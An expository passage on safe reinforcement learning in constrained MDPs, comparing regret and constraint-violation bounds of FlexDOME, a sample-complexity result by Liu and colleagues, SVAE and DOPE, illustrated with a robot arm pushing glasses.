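A learner without a known safe policy can aim for a cost below the budget and raise that target as it learns. FlexDOME, from Zuo and colleagues' paper on positive-part violation, targets an expected cost of at most $d-\epsilon_k$ in episode $k$, where the margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks over time. It also adds terms to the Lagrangian that damp swings in the penalty weight, because a large swing would push the cost over the budget despite the margin.

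The analysis bounds the loss and the violation in each episode. After an initial period, with $E_k$ and $E'_k$ for the remaining learning errors and $\Xi$ for the slack of some safe policy,

$$\text{loss of return}\le E_k+\frac{H}{\Xi}\,\epsilon_k,\qquad \text{excess cost}\le\big[E'_k-\epsilon_k\big]_+ .$$

The margin adds to the bound on lost return and subtracts from the bound on the excess. If $E'_k$ is 0.3, a margin of 0.1 allows an excess of up to 0.2, while a margin of 0.3 allows none. With episodes of 5 steps and a slack of 2, the margin of 0.1 adds 0.25 to the bound on lost return, and the margin of 0.3 adds 0.75.

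To keep the violation from accumulating, the margin must shrink no faster than the learning error. It shrinks roughly as $k^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. Adding up the margins gives a regret bound of $\tilde O(K^{5/6})$, with a total violation of $\tilde O(1)$, constant apart from logarithms. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on average loss per episode falls only to 46% of its earlier value, compared with 10% under a $\sqrt K$ regret bound. Other algorithms in the comparison by Zuo and colleagues achieve $\sqrt K$ for both regret and violation. Safety may not account for the whole difference in regret, because FlexDOME also guarantees that its latest policy converges, and those algorithms do not.

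The constant in "near-constant" is very large. For the initial period, the proof assumes the worst possible violation in every episode. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME for 80,000 episodes on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. For problems of that size, their formula gives an initial period of more than $10^{20}$ episodes, so the theorem would hold even if violations occurred in every episode of the experiment.

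The FlexDOME experiments multiplied the theoretical margin by $10^{-5}$ because the full margin was far too cautious in practice. With that change, FlexDOME kept violation near zero but had slightly more regret than its closest rival when the safety limit was fixed. Raising the multiplier reduced violation and increased regret, as the analysis predicts. The experiments are good evidence for the trade-off, but they test a version of the algorithm that the theorem does not cover.

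### The price of a final policy with no excess cost

Another way to state the price is as the number of practice episodes needed for a good final policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare two requirements. In both, the final policy's return must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If its expected cost may also exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, their algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, apart from constants and logarithms. If its cost may not exceed the budget at all, it needs about

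$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest slack that any policy achieves.

The extra factor is $(H/\zeta)^2$. To be sure of staying within the budget, the learner has to aim below it by some margin $\Delta$. This can reduce return by up to $\Delta H/\zeta$, so keeping the loss within about $\varepsilon/2$ requires a margin of at most $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. The learner therefore has to estimate costs to within that margin, which is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, and the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the precision. For 10-step episodes, the stricter requirement takes 25 times as many episodes when the largest slack is 2, and 400 times as many when it is 0.5.

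Better algorithms will not, in general, remove the need for extra episodes under the strict requirement. The number of episodes matches a lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, so some problems need that many. If a small excess is allowed, the problem is no harder than learning without constraints, since the number of episodes matches a known lower bound for unconstrained learning.

In this result, "zero violation" applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. That policy is a mixture that picks one of the training policies at random for each episode. If half of the training policies have an expected cost of 0 and half have an expected cost of 10, the mixture has an expected cost of 5 and meets a budget of 5, even though half of the training policies were at double the budget. Liu and colleagues also bound violation during training, but they use the signed total, in which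 policies under budget offset policies over it. The result therefore does not guarantee that there will be few failures during training.

### A limit on every step

A budget for the whole episode lets the arm take one very risky action if the others are safe. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, instead limit the average cost of each action to a threshold $\tau$. An action is also unsafe if it can lead to a state with no safe way to continue, such as the glass rocking on the edge of the table. The total violation is the sum of every excess over $\tau$, and steps below $\tau$ do not reduce it.

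The SVAE algorithm requires only that some safe policy exists. It treats an untried action of uncertain cost as safe until the data show otherwise, whereas DOPE treats it as dangerous until the data show it is safe. SVAE therefore needs no baseline policy, but it breaks the cost limit while it explores.

An "instance-dependent" regret bound is smaller for easier problems. One part of the bound depends on how much return varies under safe policies. Safety limits can reduce this part, because ruling out risky actions may also rule out the most unpredictable outcomes. The other part depends on how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions. For an action whose average cost exceeds the threshold by $g$, the difficulty is $1/g^2$. With a threshold of 0.05, a push that breaks 15% of glasses has a difficulty of 100, and one that breaks 6% has a difficulty of 10,000. If an action is dangerous only because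 it leads to a hopeless state 1% of the time, the difficulty of recognising that state is multiplied by 100.

In the worst case, both regret and violation grow like $\sqrt K$. If every action over the threshold exceeds it by at least a fixed amount, violation grows only like a power of $\log K$. Regret does the same on a given problem if safe policies have completely predictable returns. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains both parts of the regret, so even when returns are perfectly predictable, a learner must incur some regret to find out which actions are unsafe.

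The table compares the three recent results with DOPE. FlexDOME can estimate an unknown threshold from noisy observations, whereas the others assume the learner knows the budget or threshold.

| Result | What else the learner must know | What the theorem bounds | Growth with $K$ episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE | A safe policy and its expected cost | Regret, with every training policy within budget | Regret $\sqrt K$, violation zero |
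| FlexDOME | The slack of some safe policy, but not the policy | Positive-part regret and violation | Regret $K^{5/6}$, violation nearly constant |
| Liu and colleagues, small excess allowed | The reward and cost of every action | Lost return and excess cost of the final policy | Both shrink like $1/\sqrt K$ |
| Liu and colleagues, no excess allowed | The same, and the largest slack $\zeta$ | Lost return of a final policy within budget | Shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, but is $H/\zeta$ times as large |
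| SVAE | Only that a safe policy exists | Regret and positive-part violation at each step | Both $\sqrt K$ at worst, slower on easier problems |

### What the bounds leave out

All the results in the table are for problems with a finite number of states that the learner can visit repeatedly. Even six position measurements of the glass-pushing arm, each divided into 10 intervals, give a million states. DOPE's regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and its baseline period grows with the square of that number.

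Some theory covers larger problems by assuming they have a simple hidden structure. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) assumes that a small number of unknown features determine how states change. In its experiments on an 8-step task, where the best allowed policy earns 1 per episode, the algorithm had an estimated regret of 15,382 over 15,552 episodes, so it earned about 1% of the available return while learning. On a 12-step version, where random exploration is 81 times less likely to find the rewarding sequence, its best average reward was 0.021 and its constraint violation reached about 1,207.

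The bounds also count episodes, so they leave out the hours that repairs take.

For an evaluator, the most important omission is that a learner can have zero "violation" and still cause failures. If a broken glass costs 1 and the budget is 0.05 per episode, a learner can break about 50 glasses in 1,000 episodes with zero violation, because its expected cost never exceeded the budget. SVAE's limit on every step also allows failures, since it applies to the average cost of an action. A push that breaks a glass 4% of the time satisfies a threshold of 0.05 each time the arm uses it.

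If a failure would injure someone, a team might set the budget to zero. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy would then have any slack. The arm's allowed probability of trying an unknown push would fall to zero, and DOPE's bound, which divides by the slack, would no longer apply. The arm would have to learn about dangerous pushes where they cannot hurt anyone, such as in a simulator.
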